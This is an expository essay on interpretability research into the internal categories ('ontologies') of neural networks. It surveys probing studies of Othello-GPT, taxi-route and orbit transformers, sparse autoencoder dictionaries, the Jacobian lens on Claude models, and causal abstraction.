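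An observer who sees less of the world can need a more complex ontology. Ehrlich and colleagues built a pair of agents with five memory states each. An observer who sees both agents' symbols needs 8 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in her beliefs. If she sees only one agent's symbols, she needs about 22. The hidden symbols still affect both agents, so what she infers about one now depends on what she infers about the other, much as the unreliable messenger linked the lamp to the door. Her partition of the agents' joint histories is coarser because she receives less information, but she can no longer divide her beliefs into a separate part for each agent.

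These figures describe a perfect predictor. Trained transformers needed an average of 16 dimensions when they received both agents' symbols, and 27 or 28 when they received only one agent's. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons between networks trained on the same agents, although in one it was only two dimensions. But about six dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation in every condition, so the extra structure lies in the weaker part of the activity, where a count of dimensions is hardest to interpret.

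### Same picture, different insides

Other researchers have found trained networks that look much less orderly inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that a network that performs better must also represent its subject better. They propose that the usual training often produces a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, for example if it adds numbers one way in calculus and another in physics. It is entangled if things that ought to vary separately affect each other, for example if changing a person's hair colour in an image generator also changes the leaves in the background. They compare this to a program full of copied code, and contrast it with a "unified factored representation", where each job has one mechanism that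 doesn't interfere with the others.

Their experiment uses a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked and letting the software vary them. A small network generates each picture by taking the position of a dot and returning its colour. Over many generations, the software changed the networks' connections and added new neurons. Some of these neurons compute functions suited to regular shapes. For instance, a bell-shaped function of the horizontal position has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, so neurons that build on it can produce symmetrical patterns without extra computation.

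Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network in ordinary layers without altering what it computed. They then used gradient descent, the usual method, to train another network to produce the same picture. Because the input is a position, every neuron's response is a picture, so they could see how each network built up the skull. The evolved network came close to a unified factored representation, while the trained network was disorganised. When they changed individual connections, the changes varied meaningful features of the image far better in the evolved network than in the trained one.

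The picture shows each network's output for every possible input, so no test of outputs could tell the two apart. They resemble the squaring and adding programs in this way. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the point in terms of causes. Two representations can match on everything anyone observes and still predict different results from an intervention, even if the process behind the data divides cleanly into parts.

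The results for the skull and the five processes don't directly contradict each other, because the training data favours factoring only in the second case. Each of the five processes varies independently of the rest in millions of sequences, and tracking them separately improves the predictions from the start. There was only one skull, and its mouth never moved while its eyes stayed still, so nothing in the training data favoured a separate variable for the mouth. Picbreeder's visitors did see such variations and chose among them. Kumar and colleagues blame optimising for a single fixed target more than they blame gradient descent, and they expect other methods to produce the same disorder when used that way.

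Shai and colleagues see their result as a reason for optimism about representations, though it bears mainly on entanglement. If one linear map recovers the belief about a process correctly in every context, the network represents that belief in a consistent place. But measuring where the beliefs lie can't rule out that the network computes them through several duplicated calculations, which Kumar and colleagues call fracture.

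### Which factorisation does a network end up with?

All the evidence for factored beliefs comes from small networks trained on artificial data whose hidden processes the experimenters wrote. They needed to know those processes to fit the linear maps and to hold four processes fixed while the fifth varied. Nobody can do either for internet text. Ehrlich and colleagues say the essential next step is to find belief states without knowing the hidden processes in advance. Counting directions may also miss features that a network stores in overlapping directions, which would make its ontology look simpler than it is.

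Even in artificial data, the process doesn't always determine the factors. Alexander Boyd and co-authors had earlier studied how to split a process into parts that influence one another in one direction only. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that such a split fits the process unless some part would have to respond to something that hasn't happened yet. When the parts can respond to each other, a split is always possible, and the question is whether it saves anything.

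Counting dimensions resolves some of these cases. Treating two of the five processes as a single nine-state process is also a valid factorisation, but it would need 8 dimensions for the merged pair and 6 for the other three processes, or 14 in all, and the network settled at 11. Locatello's impossibility result doesn't rule out this kind of success, because the order of the tokens and the way the network learns both add something to the distribution of its inputs.

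But two factorisations can also need the same number of dimensions. In the hut where the door is open half the time, "lamp" and "door" are independent, and so are "lamp" and "agreement", so beliefs about either pair take two numbers. Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which of several valid factorisations a transformer would adopt, and counting its dimensions couldn't show which of these two it had.

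## Networks trained on board games, taxi routes and orbits

The experimenters who trained networks on several processes at once had invented those processes. Other researchers use sequences from familiar systems, such as a board game, the streets of Manhattan or a planet's orbit. The network receives only the moves, turns or positions. Anyone can replay a game's moves on a real board, so the belief state always assigns probability 1 to a single board position, and researchers can check claims about what the network tracks. They still have to guess which categories to look for, and in the best-known case their first guess was wrong.

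### Finding a board in a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tile names such as A4 and H6, and nothing in the input indicated that A4 is next to B4, or even that there was a board. After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%, so it can't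 have been relying on memorised games.

To find out whether the network tracked the board, the researchers recorded its activity throughout many games, along with the true state of each tile. They trained probes to predict from this activity whether a tile was black, white or empty, then tested them on positions not used in training. A linear probe, which computes only weighted sums, misclassified at least 20% of tiles. A small neural network used as a probe misclassified 1.7%.

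### What a successful probe leaves open

A powerful probe can compute something that the network itself does not. Suppose a network monitoring the hut has one number for the lamp and another for the door. No weighted sum of the two reveals whether lamp and door agree, but a small neural network used as a probe could learn to compute agreement perfectly from them, even though the first network has no variable for it. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* raises the possibility that Othello-GPT similarly holds only a compressed record of the moves, and that the probe computes the board from it.

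In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They worked on language, where a probe might predict whether a word is a noun or a verb. For the control task, the experimenter gives each word a random label and fits the same kind of probe to those labels. The network can't have learned the random labels, so any success must come from the probe memorising them. A good probe does much better on the real task than on the control task.

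Li and colleagues compared their probes with probes fitted to an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. An untrained network also preserves some information about the moves, which a powerful probe could use, but the neural-network probe fitted to the untrained copy misclassified at least 25% of tiles. Training had evidently changed what the probe could find, though the trained network may simply record the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

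Neither check shows that the network uses the information the probe decodes. A variable can be present in the activity as a by-product that nothing later in the network depends on. To test for use, Li and colleagues chose one tile in a board position and gradually altered the network's activity until the probe's output changed to a different state for that tile. They repeated this in each later layer, because otherwise those layers would have drawn on activity from before the change. Then they ran the rest of the network and compared its highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

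If the network ignored the altered tile, its choices would contain about 2.7 errors on average, counting both illegal moves it favoured and legal moves it missed. After the intervention, they contained an average of 0.12. The intervention worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network wasn't just recalling a similar game.

### "Mine" instead of "black"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in an essentially nonlinear way, because their linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white. Linear probes fitted to the same network identified up to 99.6% of tiles correctly when they instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.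 Linear probes for black and white reached only 75%, roughly the score expected from recognising empty tiles and guessing the colour of the rest.

The two descriptions are related in the same way as the columns for the hut:

| Disc | Player to move | Disc belongs to the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| black | Black | yes |
| black | White | no |
| white | Black | no |
| white | White | yes |

Any two columns determine the remaining one. A person setting up a board would use the first two and derive the third from them. The network represented the third, and a linear probe can't recover the first from the other two.

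Classifying discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the network's task because one rule about legal moves covers both players, while classifying them as black and white would require two. But after every move, all the discs already on the board change category, except those the move has just flipped. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Li's discovery to finding a grid of two sorts of seeds that shows the exact state of your game. If the seeds meant "mine" and "yours", somebody would have to swap the seed for every disc that the last move didn't flip. A transformer avoids this problem because it works out the board separately at each point in the game.

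Nanda and colleagues also used a simpler intervention, adding the direction for "mine" to the network's activity, scaled by a constant. The network then treated the tile as the player's own, with 0.10 errors on average. Adding the direction for "empty" made the network treat an occupied tile as empty, with 0.02 errors on average.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. It organised its information around rows, columns and boxes, which are the units that Sudoku's rules constrain. A human analyst would expect it to represent the puzzle cell by cell.

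### One board or many local rules

Nanda's forum post *Actually Othello GPT Has a Linear Emergent World* suggests that in a network trained on Othello games, many early circuits together compute one model of the board, and many later circuits each use it. If that description were complete, the network would always compute the state of the board before it computed the legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the earliest layer at which the probes classified all 64 tiles correctly, and the earliest at which the network's highest-ranked moves were all legal. From about the thirtieth move, the highest-ranked moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes got the whole board right, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a rough rule about an empty tile's surroundings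 may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to have at least two ways of finding a legal move, only one of which uses that representation.

A 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the board model itself is fragmented into many separate rules. One such rule might be that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 probably belongs to that player. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for single neurons that follow such rules, but keeps the two-step account in which the network first updates its board and then predicts moves from it. These positions are compatible, because the network may use local rules to compute the board and later layers may still use that board.

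Local rules can even reproduce the game exactly. For instance, A4 is legal if it is empty, B4 is "yours" and C4 is "mine". There are 960 such patterns, counting every tile a player can choose, every direction and every possible number of trapped discs. A network that had learned all 960 separately would never make an illegal move, and no test of its outputs could distinguish it from one that had learned the general rule. It would have the same variables, one for each tile, but 960 mechanisms instead of one. Kumar and colleagues call this fracture. The test with the missing opening doesn't rule out fracture either, because the same patterns occur in games that open differently.

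### A map with impossible streets

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and co-authors argued that a network can predict well even when its model of the world is wrong. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The best network, which learned from random routes, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. Vafa and co-authors then had it generate many rides and reconstructed the street map those rides implied. The map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing above other streets. When they forced detours at three quarters of the turns, the network's performance fell sharply. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

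Another test used pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a network that tracks only the intersection should accept it in both cases, but the trained network often failed to do so.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the network trained on random routes and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they took the network's average activity when the taxi was there and subtracted its average activity over all intersections. They then identified the taxi's position by finding which of these patterns was closest to the network's current activity. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

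They edited the network's representation of the taxi's location. They picked two intersections, each one turn away from the same destination but in different directions. While the taxi was at the first, they subtracted the pattern for that intersection and added the pattern for the second. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that was correct from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used patterns for random intersections.

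This experiment also shows that the directions a probe uses to read a variable may not be the ones the network uses. A linear probe identified the taxi's position with 98% accuracy, almost as well as the averages did, but edits along the probe's directions succeeded at most 59% of the time. Ehrlich and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to run a probe backwards. Latitude and longitude were also easy to read from the taxi network, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses them.

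The network also represents the streets. When researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection and gave the network a turn, the pattern that grew most was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. A separate part of the activity records the direction of the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but made the taxi much worse at reaching distant destinations. Position and direction are therefore separate factors in the network, by the test proposed for the bell in the hut.

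### Losing your place on a good map

If the map is good, the impossible streets need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues trace them to the way the network stores intersections. It has patterns for about 4,500 intersections, but 90% of the variation among those patterns lies in 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the pattern for a wrong one can become the strongest, and the network then takes a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one.

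The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. The taxi is in this situation at 0.1% of moments in training, but at 5.4% in the rides used to reconstruct the map. Only 8.5% of those rides contained an illegal turn, but the reconstruction collected the errors from all the rides, and each error added a street that doesn't exist. Forced detours also push the taxi into this rare situation.

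The test comparing pairs of routes mostly measured how hard the rest of the ride was. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs, and the network's activity gave the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the share of continuations that passed fell from 98% to 17%.

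To confirm that the network was making errors in tracking its location, they added the correct intersection's pattern after every move. The share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and successful detours rose from 63% to 72%. Tracking errors therefore explain part of the network's difficulty with detours, but more than a quarter of those rides still failed with the correction. The theorem that agents good at many goals must contain a model of their environment doesn't apply here, since it assumes reliable success at long tasks.

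Vafa's verdict holds up better for the networks that learned from efficient routes.

| Routes used in training | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection identified | Rides with no illegal turn | Successful detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 13% | 24% | 72% | 0% |
| Shortest, with noise | 17% | 12% | 75% | 0.2% |
| Random | 99.6% | 89% | 91.5% | 63% |

The first network is smaller than the other two, but the second and third are the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference. Training only on efficient routes rarely requires a network to represent where the other streets lead. Both weaker networks still had usable information about the direction of the destination.

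### Working out a state or keeping one

A network can track its surroundings by recomputing their state from the whole history at each step, or by keeping a running state and updating it. Othello-GPT can't update its board move by move, because that would take as many layers as there are moves, and it has only eight. The taxi network keeps a running position. When Beckmann and colleagues erased earlier positions from the network's activity, it could no longer track its position, but erasing the earlier turns made little difference.

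*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares two kinds of network on a simpler world. A walker on a grid takes 20 random steps and must finish at a fixed point. Predicting the rest of the walk requires only the walker's position and the number of steps taken so far. In one version, obstacles mean that the walker can only move up or down, with equal probability, from three different points, but the probabilities of later steps differ among those points.

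The trained transformers distinguished the three points. Their first layer averaged all the moves so far, which gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps, and added a code for the time. Besides the usual probes, which predict the coordinates from the activity, the researchers fitted maps that predict the activity from the coordinates. The coordinates accounted for between 86% and 99% of the variation in activity after the first layer, so the activity contained little else. Later layers used this activity to predict the next step.

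Recurrent networks, which carry a state forward, predicted the walks as well as the transformer did. Linear probes could also read position and time from the recurrent networks, but these coordinates accounted for only part of their activity. Both kinds of network make the distinctions needed to predict the walk, but only the transformer represents them as a separate map. The task therefore determined the partition, but not how the network organised it.

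A probe may also read a state that the network doesn't carry forward. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found a linearly readable running count. Transplanting that one coordinate from one text to another never transferred the answer, but replacing all the activity at the last few items did. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), researchers gave models descriptions of objects moving between boxes. Probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned, but the models hadn't organised this information by box.

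### Orbits without a force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other co-authors trained a transformer to predict where planets would be next, and it did so accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance from the star, so doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. The network's predictions implied a different nonsensical law for each slice of the data. The researchers concluded that it had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of a compact model.

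A network could lack Newton's law and still have a consistent description of orbits. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. For a planet in a plane around a star of known mass, four numbers are enough: the ellipse's size, its elongation, its orientation, and the planet's place along it. Newton's description also needs four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, and each set determines the other. In Kepler's terms,

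r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos ν),

where a is half the ellipse's longest diameter, e measures how elongated it is, and ν is the planet's angle from its closest approach. The force is then proportional to

(1 + e cos ν)² / (a²(1 − e²)²).

The two formulas for the force agree exactly, but the second is much harder to guess from examples. A network with Kepler's variables might fit one simpler formula for nearly circular orbits and another for elongated ones. Finding a different law for each slice of data is therefore weaker evidence against a consistent ontology than it seems, though it is good evidence that the force isn't one of the network's variables.

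*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) draws the same contrast between geometric fits and physical mechanisms, and treats the reason for the failure as an open question. It notes that the force did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, so more of the same data may not help. To find out whether the network has Kepler's variables, researchers would need to probe for the ellipse, then intervene to change its size or elongation without changing anything else.

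### A simpler ontology, a different one, or none

Researchers disagree about what to call a network's model when it is local or incoherent. Vafa and co-authors contrast heuristics with a world model, which suggests that a network with only heuristics has no world model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Othello-GPT learned a hidden model of the rules and the board. Beckmann and colleagues would rather study a network's separate abilities, such as representing the streets and tracking its location, than ask whether it "has a world model".

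Some networks have a simpler ontology than the world they were trained on. During training, a taxi network learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. Manhattan's intersections, about 4,500 in all, have only 104 different sets of legal turns, so a network that distinguished only those sets would have a coarser partition than the map. Even after training, the network's patterns for intersections with the same legal turns are similar. This overlap is less harmful because a network that mistakes one such intersection for another will still choose a legal turn.

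Incoherence usually makes an ontology more complicated. If a network treats the same street corner as two places, depending on how the taxi got there, it draws a distinction that the street map lacks. Its partition of routes is then finer than the true one, and a full description of it has to list the exceptions. Vafa's comparison of routes was designed to catch this error. If the tangled map were an accurate picture of the network's ontology, that ontology would be larger than a map-reader's, even though a person who sees the tangled map may think that the network understands less.

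"Mine" and "yours", and the rows, columns and boxes of Sudoku, belong to ontologies that differ from the expected ones but are no worse. A search for the expected ontology can therefore fail even when a network has a simple model. Linear probes for black and white failed although the network had a simple model of the board. Similarly, the network trained on orbits may have a simple model of them even though a search for forces failed.

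The answer "none" is hard to defend on the categorising view, because even a list of unrelated rules responds differently to different histories. It has a clearer meaning on the factoring view, where a network would have no ontology of streets if nothing in its activity tracked the taxi's position across rides. The networks trained on shortest routes come closest to this, but they still track the direction of the destination, a variable that has a consistent meaning and affects their turns.

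## Large language models

A large language model learns from what people have written about many subjects, including law, cookery and football. Shai and colleagues suggest that factored structure may persist in models trained on such complex data, but nobody knows the factors in advance. Researchers therefore have to find candidate variables in the model's activity and then work out what they stand for.

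### A dictionary of directions

Single neurons are a poor starting point for studying a model's ontology, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is that a network has to represent more features, or properties of the input, than it has neurons. On this account, each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and the directions overlap, which causes little interference if only a few features are present at once.

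A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. Write x for the list of numbers that makes up the language model's activity at one layer and one token. The autoencoder computes

f = σ(Wx + b),
x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where σ is a function that never returns a negative number. Each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ is the strength with which that direction is present. A strength and its direction together make up a latent, and the m latents form a dictionary. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make

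‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

as small as possible. The first term is the error in reconstructing the activity. The second is a penalty that grows as more latents are active or as they become stronger, and λ sets how much it counts. Afterwards, researchers read the passages of text that activate a latent and guess what it means.

The experimenter chooses m before training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether some choice of m gives a canonical list, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. They compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

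| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active at once | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 |

The error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so it doesn't indicate a size at which the list is complete. To find out what the extra latents do, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that lowered the error had added new information, while one that raised it had duplicated information the smaller dictionary already covered. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

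### Splitting, composing and absorbing

Other latents in a larger dictionary only subdivide latents from a smaller one. Earlier researchers found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting, and it resembles moving from a coarse partition to a finer one.

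Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose that a network watching the hut adds one direction to its activity when the lamp is on and another when the door is open. A dictionary with the latents "lamp on" and "door open" reconstructs this activity exactly, and if all four situations are equally probable, an average of one latent is active. A dictionary with separate latents for "on, open", "on, closed" and "off, open" is also exact, but an average of only 0.75 latents are active, so the penalty favours it. The autoencoder then describes the network's two separate features as a single feature with four possible values.

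Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a large one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". They looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. It described each direction using about four of its latents. The latent for Albert Einstein became a combination of science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. When a language model had to match such combinations to the original latents, it chose correctly among five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so these descriptions omit much of what distinguishes the original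 latents.

When one concept includes another, a dictionary can develop a problem that researchers call absorption. Suppose a model adds an "animal" direction for every animal and an extra "elephant" direction for elephants. A faithful dictionary needs two active latents for a sentence about an elephant. A dictionary can use just one if its "elephant" latent has a direction that already includes "animal". The "animal" latent is then active for animals other than elephants. Someone relying on that latent might conclude that the model doesn't represent elephants as animals, although the model's activity still contains the "animal" direction.

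The number of latents therefore depends partly on the dictionary. A good latent is evidence that some direction in the model's activity is associated with a concept, but not that the model divides the world at that level of detail, or that "blue square" is one variable rather than two. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. They found no way to identify canonical units in the two language models they studied, but they don't rule out that such units exist.

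### Seven days on a ring

A dictionary also assumes that each feature has one direction. Joshua Engels and co-authors found in 2024 that this doesn't suit the days of the week. In one GPT-2 dictionary, a cluster of latents jointly reconstructs the days as a ring. An idealised version puts day k at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday is about 0.87 from Sunday and Tuesday and about 1.95 from Thursday and Friday. A network that used this circle could find the day three days later by rotating it three sevenths of a turn. Seven unrelated latents could represent the days just as well, but they wouldn't encode which day follows which.

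A position on the ring takes two numbers to describe, but no choice of axes makes them independent. A day at the far right can't also be near the top or the bottom. The psychologists' verbal and numerical abilities, by contrast, were independent however the axes were rotated. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites this work as showing that language models have features that are "irreducibly multi-dimensional". One could count seven features here, or two, or one variable with seven values. The last answer fits the factoring view best, though one would not guess it from a dictionary's size.

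### What a model can put into words

One could ask a language model what categories it uses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a model's activity such answers depend on. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method measures how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the activity at the last layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix J for each layer. For any activity h at that layer, they then computed

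softmax(U norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales a list of numbers, U converts last-layer activity into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones this activity would, in an average context, make the model likely to say now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens. It assigns each token a direction, and they call the part of the activity that a few of these directions can account for the J-space.

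The lens shows intermediate steps that never appear in the text. When the prompt is a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

To see how much of a concept lies in the J-space, the researchers recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about that concept, and subtracted the average for other concepts. Only 6–7% of the variation in the result lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to change its choice by swapping one concept for another. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping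 the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5% of trials, and this fell to zero when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space.

The model also uses distinctions that it doesn't put there. Gurnee and colleagues showed it passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. When the model continued a passage, it broke its own lines at roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When they asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. Similarly, the model continued a story correctly in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens, but the word appeared when they asked when the events took place.

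Even when a distinction appears in the J-space, the model may not use that representation for a given task. When the model processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After the researchers replaced it with "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it continued the passage in Spanish.

So a model's list of its categories would leave out some distinctions that it uses, and asking about a distinction can bring it into the part of the activity that supports the answer. Most latents from sparse autoencoders also lie outside the J-space, and these mainly concern grammar and bookkeeping. A model's answers in an interview are therefore evidence of some of the distinctions it uses, but omitting a distinction from its answers is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

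The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear with nothing to connect them.

This makes hierarchies hard to read from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read appeared in the lens at any one time. When they all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few words, including animals it hadn't reached yet. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category through its members. The model groups the animals together, but the lens doesn't show whether it also has a separate variable for "animal".

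### Does the reasoning begin anywhere?

The 2023 post that proposed the formula F(x) = R(O(x)) suggested that a neural network might have no ontology in this sense. An image network combines edges into textures and textures into larger parts, and its later layers perform the same kind of operation, so there may be no point where description of the picture ends and reasoning about it begins. The abstractions would then be spread throughout the computation.

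Language models can turn a graded input into one of two categories, as the light sensor does. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences about a country and replaced the country's input code with a mixture of the codes for two countries, in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activity shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. They measured this without using the lens, so the change isn't an artefact of that method.

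Later operations can also share one description, as the formula requires. The researchers gave the model prompts asking for the capital of France, its language and its continent. When they made the same swap in each prompt, from "France" to "China", the model answered each question for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked most often for countries and poorly for numbers, so this evidence of shared descriptions doesn't cover every kind of concept.

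But the model keeps forming new descriptions as it reasons. When Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top rank in the lens first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers. Each result is a new description, produced by reasoning from the previous one. Many routine tasks, such as continuing a Spanish passage, don't depend on the J-space at all. So no single division into an ontology and a reasoner fits everything the model does.

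For a single question, though, the order can be clear. Replacing an intermediate concept such as "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the model than replacing the answer did. The model therefore identified the animal before it computed the number of legs. The objection is a reason not to treat one layer as the model's ontology, but it doesn't show that the model lacks intermediate descriptions.

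### Several places to cut

The post also raised the opposite possibility, that a network has many ontologies because there are several places to make the cut. In the sum, a cut after the first step gives a description such as "21, then double it and add 7". A later cut gives "42, then add 7", and the last possible cut gives "49", which the reasoner only has to say. If simple arithmetic counts as symbolic reasoning, the first two cuts both satisfy the stricter reading of the formula.

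These descriptions are stages of one calculation, so they need not conflict. A later stage can't restore a distinction that an earlier one has lost, but it may not lose any itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) assume that different inputs always produce different activity in a network, and later work treats this as a known property of transformers. If so, every layer partitions the texts the model reads as finely as possible, and even moving one comma in a sentence about a spider changes the activity after it.

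If a language model's ontology includes every distinction its internal states make, it is enormous and uninformative, and so is an untrained model's. The useful differences between layers are in which distinctions later layers can easily use. To describe these differences, researchers propose an algorithm with named variables and try to match it to the network's activity. Different algorithms can match the same network, so this method can give one network many ontologies, which is a serious problem.

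### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers call this kind of matching causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed a general theory of it. For example, a researcher might propose that a network watching the hut computes separately whether the lamp is on and whether the door is open, and rings the bell if both are true. To test this, she runs the network once with the lamp on and the door open, and once with the lamp off and the door open. She then copies whatever supposedly encodes the lamp's state from the second run into the first and lets the network continue. If the proposal is right, the bell should not ring. She repeats this for many pairs of inputs and scores the proposal by the share of correct predictions.

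First she has to find what encodes the lamp. An alignment map φ converts the activity into a new list of numbers, with a separate block for each variable in the algorithm. The map has to be reversible so that she can swap one block, convert the list back into activity and run the rest of the network.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ may be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. Their two main assumptions suggest why. If every input produces different activity in the network, φ can act as a lookup table from that activity to the values the algorithm would compute. And if each possible output has some activity that produces it, φ can convert each swapped list back into activity that produces whatever the algorithm requires. So φ can do the computation that a perfect match is supposed to show in the network.

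They also found this in practice. In one task, a model reads, for example, that Ann and Tom go to a shop and Tom gives a drink to somebody, and it has to name Ann as the recipient. Alignment maps reached a perfect score on this task with language models whose parameters were still random. The maps also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to do the task.

This resembles the argument about Putnam's rock, but the usual reply, from Chalmers, doesn't help here. Chalmers required a mapping to cover what would have happened in other circumstances, and an unrestricted φ covers every swap in the test. It also gives each variable a separate block, but it can construct those blocks from activity in which the variables were not separate. A perfect score with an unrestricted φ therefore supports no claim about a particular network's ontology.

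### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers use linear ones, and the proof doesn't apply to these. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a restriction, using linear maps that, in either direction, never move a list of numbers farther from zero. Such a map can't magnify a tiny difference in the activity into a large one.

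Restricting the search to linear maps needs a justification. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because linear maps may miss variables that a network really does encode, while unrestricted maps can find variables that aren't there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives some support for linear maps, reporting that as of 2025 nobody had found a pretrained large language model that uses a variable in non-linear form. That may be partly because most searches use linear maps.

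Another option is to measure how complicated a map has to be. Sutter and colleagues found that as training goes on, simpler maps are enough for a perfect score. Comparing trained and untrained networks then becomes informative again, because if an algorithm fits the trained network with a simple map and the untrained one only with a complicated map, training has made those variables easier to use. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off accuracy against complexity.

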